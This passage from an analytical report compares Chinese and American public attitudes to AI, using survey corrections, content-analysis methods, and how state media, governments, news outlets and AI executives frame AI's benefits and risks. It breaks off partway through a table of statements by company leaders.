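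The survey figures support parts of the argument. Chinese workers are twice as likely as Americans to expect AI to replace their jobs, which is hard to reconcile with simple optimism. Among people who trust AI, the feeling that it is being forced on them is also much more common in China than in the United States, where 48% reported it. But a tendency to agree with survey statements would produce the same result, since that question also asked for agreement. A question with named steps from "resistant" to "passionate" is more helpful. It found that 54% of Chinese respondents and 17% of Americans called themselves enthusiastic or passionate about the growing use of AI. Since 87% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, at least 33% trusted it without being enthusiastic, which is roughly the group that Qian describes.

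Other figures fit less well. If fear lay behind most of the favourable answers, more Chinese respondents would probably have said they were nervous. Only 40% did, compared with 64% of Americans, and only 26% expected people like them to be left behind. Qian could reply that people who believe they have caught the bus no longer expect to be left behind, even if fear made them run for it. That is possible, but it makes the argument hard to test with these questions.

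Comparing age groups does little to test the argument. People over 55 were adults during the layoffs, but 86% of them trust AI, almost the same as the 88% of those aged 18 to 34. Qian thinks the mentality has spread well beyond the people and places where it began, so similar levels of trust across age groups don't count against the argument. Better tests would be to compare the north-east, where the layoffs were concentrated, with the south-east coast, and to ask people whether they would still use AI if nobody else did.

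### Students at two elite universities

In April 2024 two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 518 students there and 510 at Tsinghua University, recruiting them through online forums open only to students. These students are even less typical of people in China than Ipsos' respondents. The survey is still useful because it asked about risks that the international polls barely cover and included statements that would reveal respondents who agree out of habit.

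Eighty per cent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, close to Ipsos' figure of 78% for China on a similar question in 2022. Only 17% agreed that AI might threaten the existence of the human race, and 64% disagreed. So at most 17% could have been agreeing with every statement, and even if all of them were, the formula above gives 76% for sincere agreement that AI does more good than harm.

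The students approved of AI but also had doubts about it. Half thought it would eventually become more intelligent than humans. More students chose surveillance as their top AI concern than any other risk. That is a sensitive answer in China, especially because the researchers paid participants through their accounts on the messaging app WeChat, so students evidently felt safe stating some doubts about AI. Although 85% supported regulation by the Chinese government, this is weaker evidence of concern, because it is also easy to agree that the government should be in charge of something.

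The students were less worried than Americans about the most extreme risks. In an American poll that the researchers used as the basis for their extinction question, 44% called extinction from AI somewhat or very likely. The students were also less keen on a six-month pause in developing large AI systems, with 35% in favour and 43% against, compared with 51% to 61% in favour in American polls. The students answered a year after the open letter that proposed the pause, when it was no longer news, and all these answers are now more than two years old. They suggest that in 2024 well-educated Chinese people were relaxed about losing control of AI, but they don't show what the rest of the country thought.

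### What is left of the gap

The difference in hope between China and the US remains after allowing for misreporting. It was 26 to 40 points on Edelman's forced-choice questions. Subtracting another 14 points, the amount by which people in China overstated their trust in the central government in 2018, leaves 12 to 26 points, even if Americans don't misreport at all. Correcting for the unrepresentative sample might reduce it further, though probably not by much, judging by the income figures. However, the 85% should not be read as the share of Chinese people who are enthusiastic about AI.

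The difference in fear is much less certain. If Chinese respondents understated their nervousness by 14 points, the true figure would be 54% rather than the reported 40%. If they understated it by 23 points, it would be 63%, almost the same as America's 64%. But the reported figure could also be too high, because some people agree with any statement in a survey. If a fifth of respondents did so, only a quarter of the others are nervous. We therefore can't conclude from the survey that the Chinese public is calmer about AI products than the American one. There is a real difference in hope that official framing might explain, but it is not clear that framing has made people in China less afraid.

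## Recording how China's party and state media present AI

Chinese respondents are more hopeful about AI than Americans, even after large corrections for misreporting. Official framing can explain this only if officials and state media have presented AI hopefully, so a researcher needs a record of what they published and what they took down. That record is less uniformly hopeful than the surveys might suggest, because official texts since 2024 have openly discussed job losses and even AI escaping human control.

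State media are the obvious place to look for official framing of AI because the Party sets their purpose. Under a doctrine called "public opinion guidance", which dates from the aftermath of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, the Party controls news to keep its rule stable. Lingua Sinica's *AI for Human Propaganda* (2026) explains that since 2013 the Party has also asked for "positive energy", meaning uplifting content instead of criticism. An article in People's Daily, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, is therefore good evidence of how the Party wants people to see AI, but poor evidence of what they think.

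### From articles to numbers

*Content analysis* counts what a body of texts contains, using rules that another researcher could apply to the same texts. Researchers first choose the outlet, dates and search terms, and every choice leaves something out. A search for "artificial intelligence" misses a report on driverless taxis if the reporter never uses the phrase, and it catches a speech that mentions AI once in a list of industries. A search can also return more articles than a small team can read closely, so researchers either read a random sample or use a computer to sort the whole collection. Zhu and Zhong (2024), in *Changes in Government Attention to AI Topics*, collected about 16,343 AI-related articles from People's Daily Online, the newspaper's website, for the three years to February 2024, or about 15 a day.

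People who read the articles need a *codebook*, a list of questions to answer about each one, with definitions and examples. The questions limit what the study can find. If the only question is whether an article is positive, neutral or negative about AI, an article on how the government protects workers from AI and an article that denies any danger to workers could both count as positive. To distinguish them, the codebook needs questions about whether the article mentions a harm and whom it presents as dealing with it.

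Research teams also tend to invent their own frames, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) offers frame categories that researchers can compare across studies while still naming the particular frames they find in each case.

Two people should then code some of the same articles separately to check that they interpret the definitions the same way. For example, both could read the same 200 articles and record whether each one mentions a harm from AI.

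| | Coder B: mentions a harm | Coder B: no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: mentions a harm | 20 | 10 |
| Coder A: no harm | 10 | 160 |

They agree on 180 of the 200 articles, or 90%. But each of them found a harm in only 15% of the articles, so they would often have agreed by luck. Two people answering at random at those rates would agree 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 74.5% of the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa shows how much of the remaining distance the coders covered:

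kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

Researchers usually want a chance-corrected agreement score of at least 0.7 or 0.8, so the two coders should rewrite their definition of harm and try again. At least one coder saw a harm in 40 articles, but they agreed on only half of those. Reporting only "90% agreement" would hide this weakness, which matters most because anyone studying Chinese state media is looking for these rare mentions.

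Coders who agree can still share a misunderstanding if the same person trained them. A simple count gives a front-page story the same weight as an item that nobody opened, and an archive omits whatever censors removed.

### What the studies found

The largest study covers 140,000 articles about AI from 2015 to 2018. Three communication researchers in Zurich and Mannheim compared People's Daily Online with public accounts on the messaging app WeChat, whose articles mostly resemble news stories or long blog posts. They expected WeChat writers to challenge the official view, but the coverage was similar. Government agencies and technology companies dominated both. Writers mostly discussed AI's economic potential, in strongly positive terms and with little criticism.

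The researchers combined their own reading with a topic model, a computer program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together and treats each group as a topic. The program estimates how much of an article belongs to each topic, with the shares adding up to 1. If an article is 0.5 about investment, 0.3 about start-ups and 0.2 about privacy, and the researchers class investment and start-ups as economic, it scores 0.8 on the economic frame. For tone, they divided the number of positive words by one more than the number of negative words, so an article with 12 positive and 3 negative words scores 3.

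People's Daily Online has no score for the social and ethical frame because the model found no prevalent topic of that kind there. The site may still have raised ethical questions, since a topic model picks up common themes and can miss rare ones. The tone score may also make coverage look less concerned about risk than it was, because an article about making AI safe, reliable and trustworthy is about risk but uses many positive words.

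The similarity between the two sources fits a mainstream consensus, but the study can't show what produced it. Censors may have deleted critical articles, companies may have written many of the WeChat articles to promote themselves, or the writers may have agreed with the government. The data also end four years before ChatGPT's release.

A specialist in international political communication interpreted videos from China Global Television Network (CGTN), the state's broadcaster for foreign audiences, instead of counting frames. The sample was the first 50 results for "Artificial Intelligence" on CGTN's YouTube channel on 11 March 2021, viewed on a public computer with a new email account. A pattern was clear after about 30 videos, and the other 20 confirmed it. The videos expressed hope that China would catch up with the United States and pride in what it had already built. They also expressed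 fear, but much of it was fear of China's progress that presenters attributed to Americans.

The videos did discuss dangers, especially job losses and threats to privacy. One showed Elon Musk predicting that AI would make jobs pointless, next to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, telling people not to worry. Others acknowledged worries about face recognition and then explained how it finds missing people and catches criminals. In their review, Biały and colleagues wrongly say the study found risk framings "almost entirely absent". The study doesn't show how domestic television presents AI, since CGTN has reason to look balanced to foreigners.

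In *The representation of artificial intelligence in China's regional media*, Smirnova, Ilchenko and Ju (2026) analysed 343 items that two regional newspapers published in 2024. They identified words that were frequent in some texts and rare in others, as well as pairs of words that occurred together more often than chance, and read 49 of the items closely. Dazhong Daily, in Shandong province, presented AI mainly as a tool for modernising industry and carrying out government policy. Yangcheng Evening News, in Guangdong, gave more space to international trends and the market. Regional papers evidently have some freedom to choose which benefits of AI to stress.

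None of these studies measured how the coverage affected its audience. In November 2017 a team in China surveyed 738 internet users about how often they followed AI on television, in newspapers and on social media, and what they thought of it. People who followed AI more on television or WeChat saw more benefits in it, while people who followed it more in newspapers saw fewer. No kind of media use predicted how risky people thought AI was. Media use explained a further 3.7% of the variation in perceived benefits after the researchers controlled for demographics, negative feelings about AI, and whether people expected AI to affect them personally.

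| Perceived benefits of AI, 1 to 5 | Light users of the medium | Heavy users of the medium |
|---|---|---|
| Television, people who expect little personal effect | 3.63 | 3.93 |
| Television, people who expect a large personal effect | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Newspapers, people who expect little personal effect | 3.94 | 3.60 |
| Newspapers, people who expect a large personal effect | 4.06 | 3.98 |

Television use was associated with greater optimism only among people who didn't expect AI to affect them much, as one would expect if official messages work best where people have little experience of their own. Media use was related to hope but not to fear, which resembles the Ipsos results, where China differs from America more in excitement than in nervousness. But the measure of risk was weak. One of its four statements was that AI will change people's standard of living, which an optimist could also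 agree with.

A simple account of propaganda doesn't easily explain the newspaper result, because the state controls newspapers too. The researchers suggest that reading leaves more room for reflection than watching. Sceptical people may also prefer newspapers, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also assumed that coverage of AI was mostly positive, without measuring it.

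### The documents in order

Officials and companies are the main readers of China's AI plans, but state media report on the plans, whose wording shows which risks people may safely discuss. The State Council, China's cabinet, published its first national AI plan in July 2017, aiming to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan included an instruction to use old and new media for "timely publicity of new progress in AI", so favourable coverage has been written policy for nine years. Its drafters also warned that AI could change the structure of employment and invade privacy.

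Official language on jobs has since become much blunter.

| Date | Document | Wording on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | AI is "transforming traditional views on employment" |
| August 2025 | "AI+" plan | Officials should "strengthen employment risk assessments" |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor" |
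| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Officials should "comprehensively address" the effects of new technologies such as AI on employment |
| October 2026 | State Council guidelines on AI and employment | Local governments should "exercise prudence" over AI in labour-intensive industries |

The AI+ plan both promotes AI and warns about it. The State Council wanted adoption of AI to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and promised "higher-quality, beautiful lives", according to *Where are China's AI doomers?*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. The clause on employment also told officials to steer resources towards areas that create jobs. As Sheehan points out in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, some people found it contradictory to worry about job losses in a plan for spreading AI everywhere. A few months later, a standards group issued guidance on assessing the risk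 to jobs, though companies do not have to follow it.

The safety frameworks come from TC260, a national standards committee guided by the internet regulator. In 2024 the committee treated employment as a problem of people's attitudes to work. A year later it described labour as losing value while capital, technology and data became more important. Sheehan traces the government's greater concern partly to a 2024 online outcry over driverless taxis in Wuhan.

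In 2024, TC260 listed AI that acquires resources by itself and tries to take control from humans as a future danger. In 2025 it made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. The committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps that principle. In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. It also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

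Few people read a standards committee's framework, but some will have heard about this one on television. According to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng told the programme News 1+1 that the framework has no legal force but gives regulators a ruler for measuring companies. Wen also argued that safety rules would not hold back innovation, because innovation without safety does more damage.

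Xi Jinping's language has also become darker. Early in 2026 he told Party leaders that China must not let AI "spiral out of control". In a mostly upbeat speech to scientists on 8 July, he called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from saying that AI might go wrong to saying that it is going wrong.

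The State Council's guidelines of October 2026 go furthest on jobs. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that they contain 18 tasks in six areas, from training workers in digital skills to monitoring employment risks. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, add that the government wants risk assessments for AI projects with a large effect on jobs, and wants employers to warn affected workers in advance and help them find new work. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that AI should go first to sectors that are short of labour or dangerous to work in. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, says that no authoritative policy body had called so plainly for slower adoption before, although the government still strongly favours spreading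 AI.

### State newspapers on jobs and anxiety

On 17 August 2026 People's Daily gave the top of its front page to AI, in two matching columns modelled on a traditional Chinese couplet. The left-hand article promised Chinese readers that AI would develop in a way that is "beneficial, safe, and equitable", and the right-hand one described how China would share AI with poorer countries. China Media Project (2026), a group that studies Chinese media, interprets the promise as an assurance that the leadership will keep Chinese readers out of danger. Such an assurance would make little sense to readers who had never heard that AI could be dangerous.

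People's Daily has mostly tried to calm fears about jobs. A commentary in March 2026 argued that AI was not stealing people's "rice bowls", or livelihoods. It presented the education proposals in the new Five-Year Plan, such as lifelong learning, as a safety net for workers. Sheehan notes that none of these proposals would give workers money. Farquharson describes a later series that presented data labelling, making videos with AI and training industrial robots as exciting new careers. In August the paper asked whether AI would replace human workers, but the headline of People's Daily Online's *AI reshaping the job market, creating new opportunities* (2026) emphasised the opportunities.

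Other state newspapers have been franker. The Economic Daily, a central newspaper, wrote in November about the latest restructuring at Microsoft, which affects nearly 60,000 employees. Its *全球就业格局加快重塑* ("The global employment landscape is being reshaped faster", 2026) describes large multinationals in North America, Europe and Asia replacing standardised jobs with AI. A reader could take this as a warning about AI or as a story about how foreign companies treat their staff.

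The bluntest criticism came in June 2026 from the Workers' Daily, the official trade union federation's newspaper. Its editorial asked how China could build a "dam" to protect workers' rights from the AI wave. Bloomberg's *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights* (2026) calls the appeal unusually blunt. The editorial called for stronger oversight of algorithms and a greater say for unions, and argued that the state should not let the market alone decide when AI replaces people. It criticised employers who "distil" their staff's skills, using workers' expertise to train systems that then make those workers redundant. It also said that couriers and drivers can't see how the platforms' software allocates orders and sets pay.

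The editorial was consistent with what courts and officials were already doing. The Next Web's *China’s state-run Workers’ Daily calls for a ‘dam’ to protect labour rights* reports that an arbitrator in Beijing in December 2025 and a court in Hangzhou in April 2026 both ruled against companies that had dismissed workers because AI could do their jobs. In a commentary on the Beijing case, the state news agency Xinhua argued that such companies shift an ordinary business risk onto their workers. Both outlets blamed employers for the harm and looked to the state to prevent it. Coders using a codebook with a single question about tone would score both articles as negative about AI and miss their favourable picture of government.

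Science and Technology Daily published an article on the craze for the AI agent OpenClaw under the headline "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable". Like Zilan Qian, the writer attributed the craze to a fear of being left behind. The writer asked companies to stop exaggerating what AI can do, and online platforms to stop telling people that they will fall behind if they don't use it. So at least one state newspaper regards some of the public's enthusiasm for AI as a problem. The writer wanted to calm public feeling, which also suits a government that wants people to adopt AI without worrying about their jobs.

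State journalists show much less concern about AI in their own work. In March 2026 the internet regulator co-organised a forum in Zhengzhou on using AI to produce "positive energy". According to Lingua Sinica, a People's Daily Online commentary on the forum praised AI's role in planning, gathering and distributing news, and suggested AI could add warmth to official messages. The writer did not mention the errors and loss of public trust that worry journalists elsewhere.

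### What the censors remove

The Star reports that crashes of self-driving cars have drawn wide attention on the Chinese internet and that censors have removed posts about them. State outlets have compared taxi drivers who worry about their jobs to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines in the early nineteenth century. The comparison lets a newspaper mention the drivers' complaint while dismissing it.

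Lao Dongyan, a legal scholar and professor at Tsinghua University, criticised face recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019 and later warned that a proposed national internet identity system would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) reports that the authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the professor's account, and that state media attacked Lao. Censors have also removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", and one that warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work.

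Much other criticism survives. Wang finds that people can discuss job losses and scams, particularly when they present these as matters for responsible government. Chinese outlets have published dozens of investigations into how AI affects people's lives and work, according to Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?*. Whether criticism survives seems to depend on whom it accuses. A reporter can blame a delivery company for its algorithm, but a professor who objects to the state's use of AI risks losing the right to post. The crash posts and the article about creative work fit this pattern less well, since they were about companies' products. But the government is heavily committed to driverless cars and AI tools, so officials may see such posts as attacks on policy.

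Censorship also distorts content analysis. A researcher who downloads posts after censors have removed some will find less criticism than people wrote, and probably less than some people read. The best remedy is to collect posts as they appear and check later which ones have been deleted, though this still misses what people never dared to write.

### Real risks, in official hands

On this evidence, the official message in China is that AI poses real risks and the state is managing them. This would affect survey answers differently from a message that AI is harmless. In the attitude model, reassurance can soften people's evaluation of a harm without lowering the weight they give it. Some Chinese parents told The Star that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not permit anything harmful. Their hope about AI seems to rest partly on trust in the government,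 so evidence that the government had failed to protect people might reduce that hope more than another warning about the technology would.

This reassurance is hardest to give when the danger comes from the state itself, as with the surveillance that Lao criticised. Although surveillance is kept out of public debate, it was the most common top worry among the Peking and Tsinghua students.

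## Recording how governments and news media elsewhere present AI

In China, critics can often blame companies for the harm AI does, but seldom the state. American and European critics can blame either, and opposition parties, unions and reporters can reply to a minister's speech the same evening. Their governments also promote AI, and in 2025 the American and British governments did so about as warmly as the Chinese one. This counts against the view that official enthusiasm alone makes a public hopeful, though how strongly depends on what those governments said and what the news added.

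### Race, growth, public service and rights

A quick way to find an official document's dominant frame is to look for the outcome its writers most want to avoid. In the *race frame*, which presents AI as a contest between nations that one's own country must win, that outcome is losing to another country. In other frames, it is slow economic growth, poor public services, or harm to people's rights and safety. Most documents mix several frames, so sorting them takes some judgment.

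The American government mainly presents AI as a race. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, begins by declaring that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan compares the contest to the space race and promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reproduces much of the text with its researchers' comments in *Noteworthy* (2025). In the preamble, quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump describes "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative.

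The administration does discuss risks. It wants to stop malicious actors from stealing or misusing American technology, and to fund research on controlling AI systems. It promises workers that AI will complement their work rather than replace it, but it also wants agencies to study AI's effect on jobs and to test ways of retraining people quickly. It lists distrust among the reasons sectors such as healthcare have been slow to adopt AI. It wants the federal standards agency to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk, although Americans are more pessimistic than most other publics about AI's effect on disinformation.

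Someone who believes that countries are in a race to develop AI can still think AI is dangerous, and can want their own country to have it first for that reason. In the attitude model, the race frame adds a new feature, national strength, which can make people favour rapid development without making them less afraid.

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, began his foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) with public services. He described doctors who detect disease earlier, teachers who tailor lessons to each child, and frontline staff who receive "the precious gift of time". He then turned to growth and briefly used the language of a race, warning that countries that make no AI breakthroughs will have to buy them from those that do. He named no harms that AI might cause. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in its commentary *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities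 Action Plan*, noted a shift in tone from safety and risk to opportunity and growth.

British ministers have since become more cautious. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a January progress update, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote that Britain would succeed only if people were confident that AI is safe. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the finance minister, John Healey, professed to "share the concerns of working people" and promised £10 million a year for research on AI and jobs. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that on 30 November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI could build itself without human control.

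The European Union mostly presents AI in terms of rights and safety, arguing that rules make AI trustworthy and that trust encourages people to use it. The European Commission subtitled its 2020 white paper on AI "A European approach to excellence and trust". The first article of the 2024 AI Act pairs wider use of AI with the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. In April 2025 the Commission added an "AI Continent" plan for computing centres, data and skills, so it is also concerned with competition.

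The governments of South Korea and Japan present AI mainly as a source of growth. South Korea's parliament passed a framework law in December 2024 whose title refers to both developing AI and creating trust, and President Lee Jae Myung has promised to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI research and use without setting penalties for companies. India's 2018 national strategy, under the slogan "AI for All", put public service first, concentrating on healthcare, farming, education, cities and transport.

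The last column of the table below comes from Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries.

| Place | Document | Dominant frame | More concerned than excited, 2025, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Action Plan, 2025 | Race | 50 |
| Britain | AI Opportunities Action Plan, 2025 | Public service, then growth | 39 |
| European Union | AI Act, 2024 | Rights and safety | 29 (Germany) |
| Japan | AI promotion law, 2025 | Growth | 28 |
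| India | National strategy, 2018 | Public service | 19 |
| South Korea | Framework law, 2024 | Growth, with some race | 16 |

The frames do not predict opinion very well. Japan and South Korea share a dominant frame, but South Koreans are far more excited about AI products. Germans, whose officials talk most about protecting people from AI, are much less worried than Americans, whose officials talk about winning. Six cases are too few to rule out an effect. Pew finished its interviews before the American plan appeared, so the plan can't have caused the 50%. Governments may also choose a frame to suit their public.

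### What Americans make of the race

*What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of American adults, gives the best evidence of how the race frame's main audience responds to it. In the action plan, the administration claimed that the United States led the world in data centres, computing hardware and AI models. But only 12% of Americans think their country is more advanced than China in developing AI, while 36% think China is ahead, 18% call the two about equal and 33% are not sure. People who use chatbots are no more likely than those who don't to think China leads.

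Many people who reject the official account of who is ahead in AI still care about the competition. Overall, 43% say it is extremely or very important that the United States leads the world in developing AI, 34% say it is somewhat important, and 22% say it matters little or not at all.

| How important is it that the US leads? % | Extremely or very | Somewhat | Not too or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
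| Republicans and people who lean Republican | 54 | 32 | 14 |
| Democrats and people who lean Democratic | 34 | 35 | 29 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 26 | 37 | 36 |
| Aged 65 or over | 56 | 30 | 11 |
| No bachelor's degree | 39 | 35 | 24 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 50 | 31 | 18 |

The 20-point gap between the parties fits the idea that voters take their cue from a Republican president who talks constantly about dominance. But Joe Biden, a Democrat, also wanted to keep AI technology away from adversaries such as China. If both parties' leaders treat AI as a contest with China, people who follow politics closely should accept the race frame more than others do. Education is a rough stand-in for attention to politics. Graduates do rate leadership as more important than non-graduates do, even though American graduates lean Democratic, which should lower their figure.

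Wanting the United States to lead in AI doesn't seem to ease Americans' concern about it. In Pew's June survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 77% thought it at least somewhat important for the country to lead, so more than a quarter must hold both views. Young people are the least interested in the race, and their optimism about AI fell the most in Public First's polls. Many Americans also expect some countries to lose out, with 51% saying AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries and only 7% saying it will narrow it.

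### Which harms the news reports

Any replies to officials should appear in the news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared the harms that outlets in six countries reported between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched an international news database for 40 AI-related terms drawn from New York Times articles and a catalogue of AI failures. After removing press releases and similar material, they had 178,172 web addresses, but paywalls and dead links reduced these to 31,252 articles.

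A language model, GPT-4o, did the reading in three steps:

1. It marked each article as describing an effect of AI on people or not.
2. It summarised each harm in the articles that did, which gave 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles.
3. It sorted each harm into one of seven categories, from a list that MIT researchers had built out of 56 earlier lists of AI risks.

The researchers checked each step against their own reading. In the second step, the model's summaries were satisfactory for 48 of 50 articles. In the third, the model scored 0.90 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement with the human labels, but only 0.76 on the category that covers overreliance on AI and loss of human agency.

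About four in ten of the articles reported a harm. The percentages below are shares of those articles, so they measure which harms each country's outlets reported, not how often the outlets warned readers about AI. One article can count in several rows.

| Articles reporting a harm that mention, % | US | UK | Australia | South Africa | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 44.6 | 28.9 | 25.1 |
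| Malicious use, such as cyberattacks | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 24.2 | 15.5 | 25.9 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 18.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 |

Indian and Israeli outlets paid the least attention to socioeconomic and environmental harm, a category that includes inequality and damage to the economy. Pew's 2025 survey found little worry in India and unusual excitement in Israel. This fits the idea that people worry about the risks the news covers, but other comparisons don't. American and British outlets covered socioeconomic harm almost equally, yet Americans are more worried than Britons. American outlets also covered malicious use less than outlets in any other country in the sample.

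All the articles were in English and free to read. Most Israelis read the news in Hebrew, and English-language papers reach only a minority of Indians. Contrary to some summaries of the study, the sample contains no Chinese media, so these figures can't be used to compare Chinese and American coverage.

The researchers also sorted the American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

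| Articles reporting a harm that mention, % | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7 | 25.7 |
| Malicious use | 36.2 | 43.1 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9 | 36.1 |
| Misinformation | 21.6 | 20.8 |

The right-hand column covers only about 460 articles. Outlets slightly right of centre had the highest figure for socioeconomic harm, 40.2%, so the drop appears only at the far end of the scale.

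The differences among American outlets are sometimes larger than the differences between countries. For each harm, Allaham and colleagues report a chi-square statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from those expected if all groups of outlets behaved alike. Dividing the statistic by the number of articles and taking the square root gives Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one.

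| Cramér's V | Between the six countries | Between US outlets of different leanings |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Malicious use | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 0.05 | 0.12 |

All of these are small. An article's country of origin is a very weak predictor of which harm it mentions. An American's choice of outlet matters at least as much, and a national average hides this.

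The same category can also contain opposite complaints. Under malicious use, right-leaning outlets accused the government of using AI to remove conservative thought from the internet, while left-leaning ones wrote about AI that spreads far-right conspiracy theories. Under discrimination, the right complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour, while the left wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and about a woman who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her because of a face recognition error. The pattern seems weaker in Britain. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 study which found that right-leaning outlets there stressed economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones stressed ethics, but a later study of headlines found no strong polarisation.

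It is hard to tell from these numbers how much coverage was about loss of control, because the category "AI system safety, failures and limitations" includes both chatbots that make mistakes and systems that might wipe out humanity. In this category, left-leaning outlets wrote mostly about unreliable products, while right-leaning ones wrote more about extinction and losing control of civilisation. The same three researchers separated unreliable products from existential risks in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers English-language articles from 27 countries. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, ahead of environmental ones.

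Other studies measure tone and storylines instead of harms. Freie Universität Berlin's *Weapon, wonder or both?* (2026) summarises Bárbara Mota's analysis of 6,829 articles published between 2010 and 2024 in twelve newspapers, six in richer countries and six in poorer ones. Rivalry between the United States and China was one of the main storylines, so readers far from the United States also see AI presented as a race. Newspapers in the poorer countries were more hopeful about AI, especially as a way to depend less on foreign technology, which matches the optimism of Nigerians and Indians in Public First's poll. Coverage of AI and politics grew more than sixfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

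Allaham and colleagues also mention a comparison by Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) of the frames and sentiment in AI coverage across 12 countries. They count this comparison among the few studies that cover both richer and poorer countries, and among the many that describe AI coverage in general rather than risk in particular. Little research links any of this to public opinion. Of the 251 studies of attitudes to AI that Biały and colleagues reviewed, about eight (3.2%) analysed news media.

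### Enthusiasm with a reply

In 2025 Starmer called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation", the Trump administration promised "a new golden age of human flourishing", and China's State Council promised "higher-quality, beautiful lives". The wording is so similar that it would be hard to tell which country each phrase came from. Trained coders might find differences, and the fairest test would be to have people rate translated passages without knowing which government wrote them. By late 2026, Xi Jinping and Andy Burnham had also both warned about losing control of AI.

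But Americans and Britons also hear other powerful people contradict official promises. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI and called the policy dangerous, so Americans have heard two presidents disagree about how much AI needs regulating. Congress removed a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a bill that the president wanted. In Britain, trade unionists sit on the panel that advises the government on AI and jobs. Kendall praised the government's progress, but a few months later complained in *Prepare or decline* (2026) that AI had not been a top priority for the government.

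Reporters have exposed harm by the state. American journalists found racial bias in COMPAS, software that courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and their reporting showed Americans that the government may be at fault. Allaham and colleagues credit reporters with helping to expose the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Chinese reporters investigate AI too, but they mostly blame employers and platforms.

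*Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American daily newspapers, found that their tone on AI was generally cautious but became more positive when only a tool's developers or sellers discussed it.

Open debate does not always produce criticism of AI, however. Kendall wanted the government to do more with the technology. Commenting on the action plan, CNAS's Vivek Chilukuri questioned the word "dominance" but agreed that America should "obviously seek to secure and extend this advantage". Politicians and experts can debate methods for years without anyone telling the public that not racing is an option.

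João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less hype than critics had claimed, and frequent comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. All three papers treated AI's arrival as unavoidable and only its course as uncertain. Magalhães thinks this served the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. Chinese officials also present technological change as inevitable. Since both publics hear that message, it can't by itself explain why one is so much more hopeful.

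## Recording how AI companies present AI

Governments and the companies that sell AI both promote it, and the companies' messages can support or contradict the official account. In the United States they do both, because the executives who promise abundance also warn of mass unemployment or worse. Chinese companies' messages mostly match the state's.

### Promises and warnings from the same people

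In 2025 the heads of four leading AI companies each told the public to expect great benefits from AI and also gave it reason to worry.

| Speaker | Date | Promise | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | April 2025 | AI could help end all disease, perhaps within about ten years | People could misuse AI or lose control of it |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2025 | Cancer cured and the economy growing by 10% a year | AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years |
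| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June and July 2025 | Enormous gains in quality of life | "No one knows what happens next" |
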